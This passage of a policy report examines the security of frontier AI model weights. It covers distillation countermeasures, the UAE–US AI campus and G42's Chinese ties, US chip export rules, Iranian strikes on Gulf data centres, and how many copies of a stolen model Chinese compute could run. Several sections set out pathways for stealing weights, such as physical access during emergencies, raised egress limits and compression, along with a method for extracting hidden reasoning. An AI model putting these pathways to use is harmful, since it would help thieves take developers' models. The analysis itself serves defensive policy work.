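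Anthropic does some of both. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training but also makes it harder for honest users to find where an answer went wrong. Google similarly hid Gemini's reasoning, after researchers had used it in prominent early work. Since Fable 5.1, software connected to a new account can't change the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning builds on. This blocks a common way of extracting hidden reasoning, but presumably also inconveniences programmers who edit long conversations for ordinary reasons.

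Anthropic may require users whose accounts look suspicious to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers often abused these accounts. Honest students and small companies now face the stricter checks too.

Altering replies could do more harm than any of these. The agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers, but a legitimate customer flagged by mistake may build those answers into software or rely on them at work without ever finding out, whereas a wrongly banned customer at least knows it and can complain. Neither the customer nor an outside researcher could easily tell an altered answer from an ordinary mistake. Anthropic said in February that it wanted countermeasures that didn't degrade the service for legitimate customers, but whether it can achieve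 this depends on how rarely it flags the wrong people.

In Senate testimony in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. The trade-off gets worse if only some companies tighten their safeguards, because their customers face the restrictions while copiers can get data from other models. Z.AI, for example, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards. It got its data instead from Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, which its staff thought were less well protected.

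A developer could go further and offer its best models only in its own apps, or only to selected customers. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling direct access, which other businesses need to build products on its models. As long as companies sell that access, he thinks it is almost impossible to prevent distillation completely, and he expects limits on chip sales to have much more effect.

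## The UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi

Limits on chip sales to China also have to cover data centres in other countries, because a Chinese company may be able to rent chips there that it can't buy. The largest AI campus planned outside the United States is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42, an Emirati company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building it. Critics worry that Chinese users could access the chips and that the Emirati government could copy the models running on them.

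### What the partners are building

The presidents of both countries attended the unveiling on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will cover 10 square miles, use nuclear, solar and gas power, and have a capacity of 5 gigawatts. The industry measures data centres by electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell processors fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which implies about 1.75 million for the whole campus. At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE does now, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

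A week after the unveiling, six companies announced the campus's first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE (the official Emirati account is mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'*, 2025). G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it (Converge Digest, *Stargate UAE G42 and OpenAI Plan 1 GW Cluster in Abu Dhabi*). Nvidia supplies the AI systems, Cisco the networking and security, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank is a backer. The deal also includes Emirati investment in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

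Only a small part of the campus has been built. In December 2026, Khazna, G42's data centre company, said it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned total. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular use. The Emirati embassy in Washington had promised 500 megawatts in 2026. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion and reports that later phases will probably be spread across several sites because of the war.

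### G42 and its Chinese ties

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother and the chairman of G42, the company building the campus. He also heads MGX, a state-backed investment company that has bought stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

*The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS by researchers who visited the UAE in late 2024, links G42 to DarkMatter, a state-controlled company that hacked and spied on journalists, activists and opponents of the government. DarkMatter was dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it.

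G42 also had close links to China. It ran its data centres partly on equipment from the Chinese technology company Huawei and invested in Chinese firms including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to a *Financial Times* report described in Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), American intelligence concluded in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, and that China then used it to improve two air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory".

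Under American pressure, G42 sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese companies in November 2023, by its own account. It also removed Chinese hardware that one of its representatives valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", developed in consultation with both governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

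The UAE then agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips and other technology, according to Reuters. An Emirati official had already told the CSIS researchers that "decoupling" from China was necessary in the "isolated part of our economy" that works with the United States on sensitive technology. Decoupling only in that part would still allow other business with China, which was the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023. The two countries also cooperated on 5G networks, drones and other military technology.

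The evidence that G42 removed the Huawei equipment is fairly good, because Microsoft told the researchers that its own staff watched the removal. The sale of the investments is less convincing. CSIS reports that they went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi company overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon. Other Emirati companies kept working with Huawei, including the state telecoms company e&, which owned 40% of Khazna as of 2021. China never complained in public about losing its contracts, although it has retaliated when other countries did similar things. The researchers wondered whether the Chinese and Emirati governments had reached a quiet understanding.

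### The controls on access

The two governments have published only general terms for the campus. Much of the other public information comes from press reports or from G42's descriptions of its own security.

Under a preliminary plan from May 2025, the UAE would import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 400,000 going to sites run by American companies and 100,000 to G42, according to Middle East Eye. At that rate, filling 5 gigawatts would take about three and a half years. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state who will own the chips in Stargate UAE. G42 (2025) describes the cluster as one it is building "for OpenAI", which could mean either that G42 will rent its own chips to OpenAI or that it will house American-owned ones. Ownership would matter most if the partners fell out, because the owner would have the better claim to the chips.

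OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the cluster, which means deciding which programs it runs and who may log in. A different company could run the building, and would then hire the guards, repair the cooling and decide who can touch the machines. The May 2025 announcements leave unclear how G42 and its partners will divide these jobs. Confidential computing wouldn't fully protect the cluster from the building's operator, since it is weakest against someone who can physically reach the hardware.

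The published terms reserve the campus's compute for American hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and "approved cloud service providers". They don't specify who approves a provider or on what grounds. The restriction also covers only the companies that rent directly, not their customers, and the risk that a Chinese developer gains access to the compute depends mostly on those customers.

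Both governments promised to improve "know-your-customer" rules, which require a provider to find out who its clients really are. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), G42 says it already screens customers, workers and visitors at its own data centres, employs no Chinese nationals there, and keeps the computers on separate systems from the cameras and cooling. It says it also watches for changes in compute use that might mean a customer is training a dangerously large model. Mondaq explains that under US guidance from May 2026, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needs a licence to receive advanced chips, even in the UAE. But a buyer can hide behind a shell company, as MiniMax allegedly did to resell access to Claude.

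Diversion can mean smuggling chips out of the building or using them in place to do work for a forbidden user. G42 says its "Regulated Technology Environment" deals with both through access controls, staff screening, constant monitoring and the separation of restricted equipment. The environment follows principles from the same US government catalogue of security controls that the draft SL5 Standard builds on.

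In February 2026, G42 announced another system, the "Common Operating Picture", which would verify where each American chip is and use cryptography to track the work it does. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress the system was a voluntary pilot. A month later, American and Emirati officials discussed it in Washington. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the State Department as calling the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational", while G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the tracking system. The embassy writes as if G42 already tracks every token on the cluster, which goes further than either description.

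If the system works, location checks should reveal a missing rack of chips, but not a customer that is hiding its identity. Tracking workloads helps only if somebody has identified the customer correctly. American officials would also be relying on equipment that G42 installs and runs, although the Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE who can at least make independent inquiries.

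The weights of some American frontier models are probably in the UAE already, though not necessarily those of the newest models. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips there to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. G42 has also advertised the new campus for "low-latency inferencing", meaning running models close to their users. In its announcement, OpenAI neither promised nor ruled out training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi.

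Those weights may be protected only to typical American commercial standards. G42 and Microsoft told the CSIS researchers that security at the data centre they toured matched those standards, and the researchers found nothing to contradict this. But they doubted that such standards would be enough to protect data centres in either the UAE or the United States against attacks by states.

### How the chips got there

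Washington first gave export licences for chips in the Gulf to American companies and only later to Gulf ones.

| Date | Recipient | What Washington allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Microsoft | Nvidia H100 chips for a site that Microsoft operates |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | The equivalent of 60,400 more A100 chips, an older Nvidia model |
| October 2025 | American companies such as Oracle | Chips worth billions of dollars |
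| November 2025 | G42, and Humain of Saudi Arabia | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each |
| July 2026 | The UAE government, G42 and eight American companies | Advanced chips without a licence |

Microsoft says it got its early licences largely because of its work to meet strict cybersecurity and national security conditions. G42 wanted its own chips but was not included in the October 2025 approvals. G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, got their licences on 19 November. The licences depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

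Both companies had hoped for far more chips. G42 had asked for 100,000 a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. Humain received some of its chips in December 2025. In May 2026, the Emirati ambassador announced that a first batch had reached the UAE but did not say how many chips it contained. Just Security attributes the delays to disputes inside the American government. The Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals until the UAE made progress on its promised investments, and the State Department hinted at continuing security concerns.

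### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, put the UAE in the same favoured category as longstanding NATO allies. The rule appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Most buyers in the UAE still need a licence for advanced AI chips, but it exempts three groups:

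- Government agencies of the UAE, including its armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences.

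BIS justified the decision by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war with Iran and its export controls. An Emirati minister called the decision a recognition of the country's compliance system, Varghese reported in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*. The change also gives American technology companies a chance to earn more in the UAE, as Freifeld noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

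G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April or apply for approval again, but the rule doesn't define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of G42, and its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. American owners would give Washington more legal power over G42, but its data centres would remain under Emirati jurisdiction. The exemption for the UAE's own government agencies has no end date.

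Just Security argues that the old licences limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE, and that these limits disappear when no licence is needed. BIS says in the rule that approved companies are still subject to its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users. These claims can both be true. G42, for example, still may not supply chips to a banned military user, but without the reports on customers and security that a licence can require, officials are less likely to find out if somebody breaks the rules.

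In the rule's only sentence on MGX, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the company for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that MGX isn't on the approved list. MGX must still apply for a licence each time, though it can expect approval.

### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

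Senator Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule "corrupt" on the day it was announced, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had used USD1, a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. President Trump's family has a financial interest in World Liberty Financial.

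USD1 is a stablecoin, designed to stay worth one dollar. Its issuer, World Liberty, takes in real dollars and can earn interest on them for as long as the coins remain in use. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites an estimate that a 4% return on the $2 billion held in USD1 would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. World Liberty announced the deal in May 2025, the same month the presidents unveiled the campus.

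The Democrats' report also describes an earlier deal, in which a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration. G42's chief executive and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board. Warren wants the commerce secretary and the head of BIS to testify about the rule, including the danger that technology will reach China through G42.

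CNBC notes that nothing in the rule shows these dealings influenced it. The Democrats' report is partisan, and its list of payments followed by favourable decisions doesn't prove that the payments caused the decisions. The war with Iran gave the administration a separate reason to reward the UAE. Still, the conflict of interest gives outsiders reason to wonder what officials considered besides security. That makes the decision to relax the control weaker evidence that officials judged the risk acceptable.

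### The case for building in the Gulf

AI developers need a great deal of electricity and money, and the UAE has both. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join OpenAI's next financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Brett McGurk, a former White House official who advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, has said he doesn't know how the United States can win the AI race without partners who have capital and energy. The campus could also give faster service to customers in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, since nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of it.

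The UAE could also build quickly. Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months there before the war, compared with two years in the United States. A six-month delay caused by the war would exceed that advantage of about two months.

A second argument is that the Gulf will buy AI infrastructure from someone. Supporters of what the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls "compute diplomacy" would rather the Gulf bought from American companies than from Huawei. A country that builds its data centres, software and training courses around one supplier will find it expensive to switch. Mohammed Soliman, a researcher at the institute, thinks American-aligned data centres in the Gulf could also help the United States outcompete Chinese AI across Africa and South Asia.

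This approach got results with G42, which scrapped its Chinese hardware and accepted American standards because it wanted American chips. But the CSIS researchers note that China can't yet supply a comparable package of chips, models and cloud services at the same scale. If so, the UAE has no alternative for now, and Washington could have asked for more before granting the July exemptions. Supporters can reply that China's offer will improve, and that a customer who feels badly treated now may remember it.

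The third argument is that Americans will keep control of most of the machines, running four out of every five chips under the reported division. OpenAI could cut off the campus's access to its systems, delete the weights there and refuse to send new models. The US government could stop further chip shipments. A government that seized the campus would get chips that slowly become outdated, and it would lose its partners and probably much of its access to the American economy.

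The UAE's record also gives good reason to think that it can keep a bargain. According to its embassy, the UAE has safeguarded American nuclear technology. An Emirati state fund also helped build up GlobalFoundries, a chip maker that has produced classified microchips for the American military for more than 15 years. But GlobalFoundries makes those chips in New York and Vermont, where the American government has jurisdiction.

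### The case against

The strongest objection is that a host government can get in without hacking. It can send police or intelligence officers into the building, order a local company to let them in, or plant someone on the maintenance staff. RAND has warned about data centres in some foreign countries because of this danger, and DarkMatter's history suggests that the UAE has had few scruples about surveillance.

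The Emirati government can also put pressure on the campus's staff. Only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce was educated in the country, according to a report cited by Just Security, so the campus will probably depend on foreigners whose right to live there is controlled by the Emirati authorities. A Saudi royal allegedly tried to recruit Alfozan while he was working in California. A Gulf government could pressure an engineer living on its own territory much more easily.

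American control and the threat of lost business strongly discourage an open seizure, but they do much less to deter quiet copying, because the UAE would face consequences only if somebody noticed. An intelligence service with time and physical access could study one server at a time while the campus kept running normally. Perhaps the most important security question about the site is whether American operators could detect this, which is not clear from the published terms.

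The UAE's leverage also grows with the share of a company's computing located there. If OpenAI had 5% of its computing in Abu Dhabi and the site shut down, the company could probably manage by slowing some services. If the share were 40%, it would have to turn customers away, and the UAE could ask for favours without an explicit threat. Washington has leverage too, because it could halt chip shipments, but that would hurt the campus over several years as its chips aged, whereas an Emirati shutdown would hurt OpenAI the same day.

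If the Gulf funds join OpenAI's next round, the UAE will be its host, its customer and a larger shareholder, and OpenAI will have a strong reason to argue in Washington for policies that preserve the relationship. The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) reports that Emirati officials at the March 2026 talks said they wanted closer alignment with American technology while continuing to make their own sovereign decisions. That is a normal position for a government, but it means the two countries' interests could diverge.

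Leakage to China would be harder to detect than a shutdown. The CSIS researchers point out that someone can use a chip remotely while the hardware stays where it should be. A Chinese developer could rent time through a company registered in Dubai, and its work might look like any other customer's. The transfer of G42's Chinese investments to Lunate shows how a tie to China can leave one company's books and continue elsewhere under the same man. Senate Banking Democrats also object to G42 owning the tracking system, because ownership lets G42 shape the standards Washington uses to judge it.

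Just Security adds that the United States seems to have received little in return for the July rule. The publication found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will now probably ask for the same treatment, and each new exemption would add places where American officials have to look for leaks.

Some of these dangers exist everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly at or just below SL3, so Chinese hackers might also steal their weights from a data centre in Virginia. The campus adds a second government with the means to take the weights. CSIS recommended that the United States support projects led by Microsoft but "proceed with caution" over the UAE's wider ambitions. The July rule went well beyond that by giving G42 and the Emirati armed forces chips of their own.

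### Running models there and training them there

The risks depend a good deal on what American developers use the campus for.

| | Running a released model | Training the next model |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief could take | Finished weights and customers' requests | Unreleased weights, versions from before safety training, and training methods |
| Traffic with the outside world | Constant, because customers need answers | Very little once the data has arrived |
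| If the host shuts the site | Customers lose service or move to other data centres | The run stops, and the next model is late |
| If someone tampers with the model | Users of that site get altered answers | The fault may end up in every copy |

Training looks safer in one respect, because a developer can cut a training cluster off from the internet almost entirely, and a very low egress limit would slow the theft of weights over the network. But the limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a disk or passing on a training method from memory, and a large training run needs researchers and engineers who know such methods.

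The theft of a training run would also be a greater loss than the theft of a released model, because it could give the thief an unreleased model and some of the knowledge needed to build its successor. Someone who steals a released model gets abilities that anyone can already buy, though the thief gets them without the safeguards.

G42 or Humain could also train frontier models of their own. According to Just Security, the best American chips could make this possible, though both companies have recently focused more on using existing models, and G42 has less talent and capacity than the largest American AI companies. The United States would then have helped create a frontier developer answerable to a Gulf government, which could share its models with whomever it liked, though no American weights would be at risk. G42's monitoring for large training runs is meant to detect those of its customers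 and would not constrain G42 itself.

An American developer could reduce the danger by training its models in the United States and sending Abu Dhabi only those it already sells widely. A theft would then harm it less, and it would still get most of the benefit of being close to customers. But it could not use Gulf power for its largest training runs, which is part of the attraction of a 5-gigawatt campus.

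## Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres

A developer that runs its models in Abu Dhabi relies on machines within range of Iranian missiles and drones. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name. The March strikes cut off services, and some customers lost their data. There is no public evidence that the strikes exposed any secrets, but a damaged data centre is easier to steal from.

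### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at neighbouring states that host American forces, including the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a group of data centres in each country. AWS divides each group into "availability zones" with separate power supplies, so a failure in one shouldn't stop the others.

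At about 4.30 pm local time on 1 March, something hit an AWS availability zone in the UAE and started a fire. In its first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, AWS described what hit the zone only as "objects". The fire department cut the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on.

Problems began in Bahrain the next morning, and AWS at first described them as a "localized power issue". About 18 hours later it confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged one in Bahrain, according to notices preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

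Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the strikes on Amazon's data centres and said it had attacked the company for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Reuters called the UAE strike the first known military action to disrupt a big American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

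AWS's forecasts for Bahrain got steadily worse. The later notices are in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*.

| Date | What AWS told customers about Bahrain |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:03 UTC | Recovery will take "many hours" |
| 2 March, 14:23 UTC | Recovery will take at least a day |
| 3 March, 00:22 UTC | Recovery will be "prolonged" |
| 30 April | Recovery will take several months |
| 15 September | AWS can't restore data held only in Bahrain, and will give another update in early 2027 |

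The attacks continued, with drone activity disrupting AWS's Bahrain sites again later in March. In April, AWS lost a second zone there, which took the whole group of zones offline. MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS, was urging its customers in March to move their databases elsewhere. By April, those who had left theirs in Bahrain could no longer move them, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

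*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS gave up on recovering the data in one of its three UAE zones and was still repairing the other two in September. Most customers in both countries had already moved. The disruption had by then continued for five months after a ceasefire ended the main fighting on 8 April.

The attacks extended beyond Amazon. Egypt Independent counted at least five data centres in the Gulf region that Iran or the United States had attacked, including one in Iran that the United States hit.

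### The threat to Stargate UAE

Around the end of March, the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they considered targets. It included G42, Oracle and Cisco, three of the partners in Stargate UAE. According to Quartz's *IRGC threatens US tech companies Middle East*, the Guards told the companies' employees to leave their offices at once and people living within a kilometre to evacuate.

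On 3 April, Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened Stargate UAE in a video. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* quotes him as promising "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology sites in Israel, and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders, if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants. The video then showed satellite pictures of the Stargate construction site. The Next Web (2026) described the video as the first time Iran had named the campus.

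Two people confirmed to Reuters that the video showed the campus's correct location, which hadn't been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. A campus of that size is hard to hide from satellites, so its builders can't rely on secrecy to protect it from missiles. The ceasefire began five days after the video, and Reuters did not mention a hit on the campus in its September account.

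### The redesign

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. In September, six people told Reuters that the government was revising the project, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering putting some halls underground. Halls holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains, which the UAE has in its north and northeast.

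The new plans also include missile and drone interceptors and electronic jamming. Builders would probably use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling. The first phase is to continue at its current site, with some extra protection against air attacks.

G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security and resilience. This is consistent with the report, since the first phase is going ahead and G42 didn't deny that later phases might move. Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the project's cost and schedule.

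Scroll.in points out that Washington designed its security framework for the Gulf to keep Nvidia chips out of Chinese hands, not to protect the data centres that hold them. Sam Zabin, a fellow at CSIS, said that officials and companies had "prioritised expansion over kinetic risk mitigation" (protection against physical attack).

The strikes haven't ended the Gulf's AI plans. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argued in May that Iran had tried and failed to create hesitation about the UAE's AI infrastructure. Washington's July chip rule and the completion of the campus's first buildings support his view.

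### How a strike could expose secrets

AWS's notices describe lost data and lost service but don't mention theft or AI models. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's online services went down for 48 hours that week. *UAE banks and financial companies operating normally, central bank says* (The National, 2026) reports the bank's statement that the disruption never compromised customer data or the security of its systems. The bank didn't say whether the AWS fire had caused its outage. The leaks discussed here are therefore inferences, although some of the conditions that would make them possible occurred in March.

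**Damaged or abandoned hardware.** When a computer loses power, it soon loses the contents of its working memory, including any weights in use, but copies on storage drives survive. A thief can't read an encrypted drive without the key, but might find the key too if the developer kept it in the same building.

Companies normally wipe or shred old drives, but they can't wipe a drive without power or shred one they can't reach. AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE, but it hasn't explained in its notices what will happen to the old drives. Some of them may have been readable even though AWS failed to restore the data.

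Chips could also go missing after an attack. G42 is exploring a tracking system that would check where each American chip is, but the system couldn't tell a destroyed chip from a stolen one that is switched off, because neither would respond. Somebody would have to search the wreckage and count the chips to find out whether any were missing.

A sealed weight module would help here, and Gekker and colleagues suggest using one where confidential computing isn't secure enough. If a strike made the module erase its secrets by mistake, the developer would lose only a copy of the weights, which it could replace from another site. By contrast, some of AWS's customers in Bahrain had no other copy of their data.

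**Emergency access by outsiders.** The UAE's fire department decided when an AWS data centre could have power. AWS said that repairs in Bahrain required coordination with local authorities and checks that the site was safe for its staff.

Nobody has reported that an outsider misused this access. But the rules that protect weights are hard to follow in a burning building. For example, a fire crew can't wait for the escorts that the draft SL5 Standard requires. Cameras and electronic locks may also fail without their own power supply. An intelligence officer could come in with the crew and remove a drive, or attach a cheap device like the one *TEE.fail* describes to a server.

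The cautious response would be to treat any machine that outsiders handled without supervision as compromised. That is expensive when chips are scarce, and customers waiting for service add to the pressure to switch the machines back on.

**Hurried moves of data** are the best documented. AWS urged customers to move out of the region while some of the tools for doing so were impaired, according to Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026). To avoid losing data, AWS also suspended the automatic deletion of old backups where it could, so copies that would normally have been deleted remained. The UAE's central bank, which usually requires banks to keep customer data in the country, temporarily let them move some of it abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026).

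No leak is known to have resulted from the attacks. But a theft might go unnoticed during a hurried evacuation, because staff open new connections, make extra copies and expect heavy outgoing traffic. Suppose a developer raised its egress limit to 1,000 gigabytes a day during an evacuation. A thief who could use the whole allowance could take the 2,000-gigabyte model from the earlier example in two days, or in three hours after compressing it sixteenfold.

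A developer can avoid most of this by planning ahead. It has the weights of a released model elsewhere, so it can delete the local copies instead of evacuating them, and leave the limits on those servers in place. Customer data and half-finished training runs are harder to deal with, unless the developer has been backing them up abroad.

**Seizure.** No public account describes anyone seizing a Gulf data centre during the war. Iran attacked from the air, which destroys equipment without giving the attacker possession of it. RAND's experts gave military takeover a low score even for the strongest attackers. The more likely danger is that the host government or another country's spies would take advantage of an Iranian attack. Warnings like the one from the Revolutionary Guards could make this easier if they persuaded security staff and engineers to leave.

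Attackers would gain more from seizing a site that is still running, because its machines hold the weights and the keys in memory. One defence is to make the machines fetch their keys from another country each time they start, and shut down if they lose contact. Whoever seized the building would then probably get only encrypted files. But this defence would also let an attacker shut the site down by cutting its communication cables.

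### Several sites instead of one

Splitting the campus into several sites would limit what Iran could destroy in one attack. A single campus would be too large for one missile to destroy, but a strike on its shared power or cooling equipment might shut down much of it. If the capacity were divided equally among five sites, losing one would remove a fifth of it.

Splitting up a site helps against a single strike, but much less against a long campaign. AWS already had several zones in each country, and the attacks still damaged two of the three in the UAE within about a day. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded" what its services could withstand. It therefore advised customers to move to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region rather than elsewhere in the Gulf.

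Storing model weights at more sites usually makes them harder to keep secret, because a thief needs to succeed at only one. If spies had a 2% chance each year of stealing a model from any given site, using five independent sites would raise the yearly chance of losing it to about 10%. Each site also needs its own guards, repair crews and vetted engineers. AGSI stresses that cloud services depend on power, cooling and fibre routes as well as data centres, and a network of sites has more of all these to protect.

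The effect depends on what the sites do. A developer could preserve much of the benefit by keeping its best model at one or two well-protected sites and using the rest for less sensitive work. Training one large model across all of them would be harder to secure, because the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data.

Some of the building work could help protect against both attack and spying. An underground hall has fewer entrances and is easier to shield against eavesdropping, though its power and cooling may still depend on equipment at the surface. Air defences probably do nothing for secrecy, and they could bring more of the host country's soldiers close to the machines. They also let some attacks through. The UAE had shot down more than 2,000 Iranian drones by 10 May, but a few others put AWS out of action.

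### Compared with the United States

Data centres in the United States are much less exposed to this kind of attack. Iran can't easily reach them with the drones and missiles it used in the Gulf, and Quartz reported that the Guards' threats were against companies' sites in the Middle East, not their American ones. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that the 2025 agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia could put important American strategic assets in a volatile region. It argues that the commercial factors companies weigh when choosing a site don't reflect the resulting risks to national security.

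American data centres are at risk too. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's attacks on digital infrastructure* points out that cyberattacks and natural disasters can disable a data centre anywhere, and cites an accidental fire in South Korea that brought down AI applications. A saboteur could also attack an American site from inside the country. A developer in Virginia therefore also needs backups and an emergency plan.

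American and Gulf data centres differ more in who would control the response to an attack. Firefighters would enter without the usual vetting in either place, but in the United States they would answer to American authorities, and a developer could ask the FBI to help secure the building. In the Gulf, the people in charge of the emergency would work for a government that may want the weights.

Losing Gulf sites would still be less serious than losing Gulf oil. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that no single place controls compute, because the chips, software, energy and data centres it depends on are in different places. A developer with spare capacity at home could move its customers there, but the head of an Amazon partner company told Haranas that spare capacity is scarce. Although a bank can restore its records on rented servers in Europe, a developer that lost a gigawatt of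 AI chips might not be able to find replacement capacity anywhere.

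## Compute in China and Chinese use of compute abroad

Stolen model weights are useless without enough hardware to run them, so China's supply of compute largely determines what it would gain from a theft. American export controls aim to limit that supply, but Chinese companies have got around them by renting chips in other countries and, in some cases, by buying smuggled ones.

### How many copies a thief could run

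Nvidia's H200, the best-known chip that American rules currently allow China to buy, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Fifteen could just hold the 2,000-gigabyte model from the earlier example, but H200s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice a thief would use two servers, or 16 chips. With 100,000 H200s, the thief could load 6,250 copies of the model.

Each copy can handle many requests at once. The 16 chips have 2,256 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves about 256 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. If a long task took up 5 gigabytes (an invented figure), one copy could work on about 50 tasks at a time.

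| H200 chips | Copies of the model | Long tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 3,100 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | About 310,000 |

Speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can read their memory. An H200 reads about 4,800 gigabytes a second, so 16 of them can read the whole model about 38 times a second, which limits each task to about 38 tokens a second. Many recent models run faster because they use only some of their weights for each token.

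The calculation assumes that every chip works, that fast networking connects the servers, and that the thief has good software for running a model across them. It also assumes that the chips are all available, but Chinese companies already use theirs to serve customers and train models. However, a version compressed to 4 bits per weight would fit on four chips, so 100,000 chips could hold 25,000 copies.

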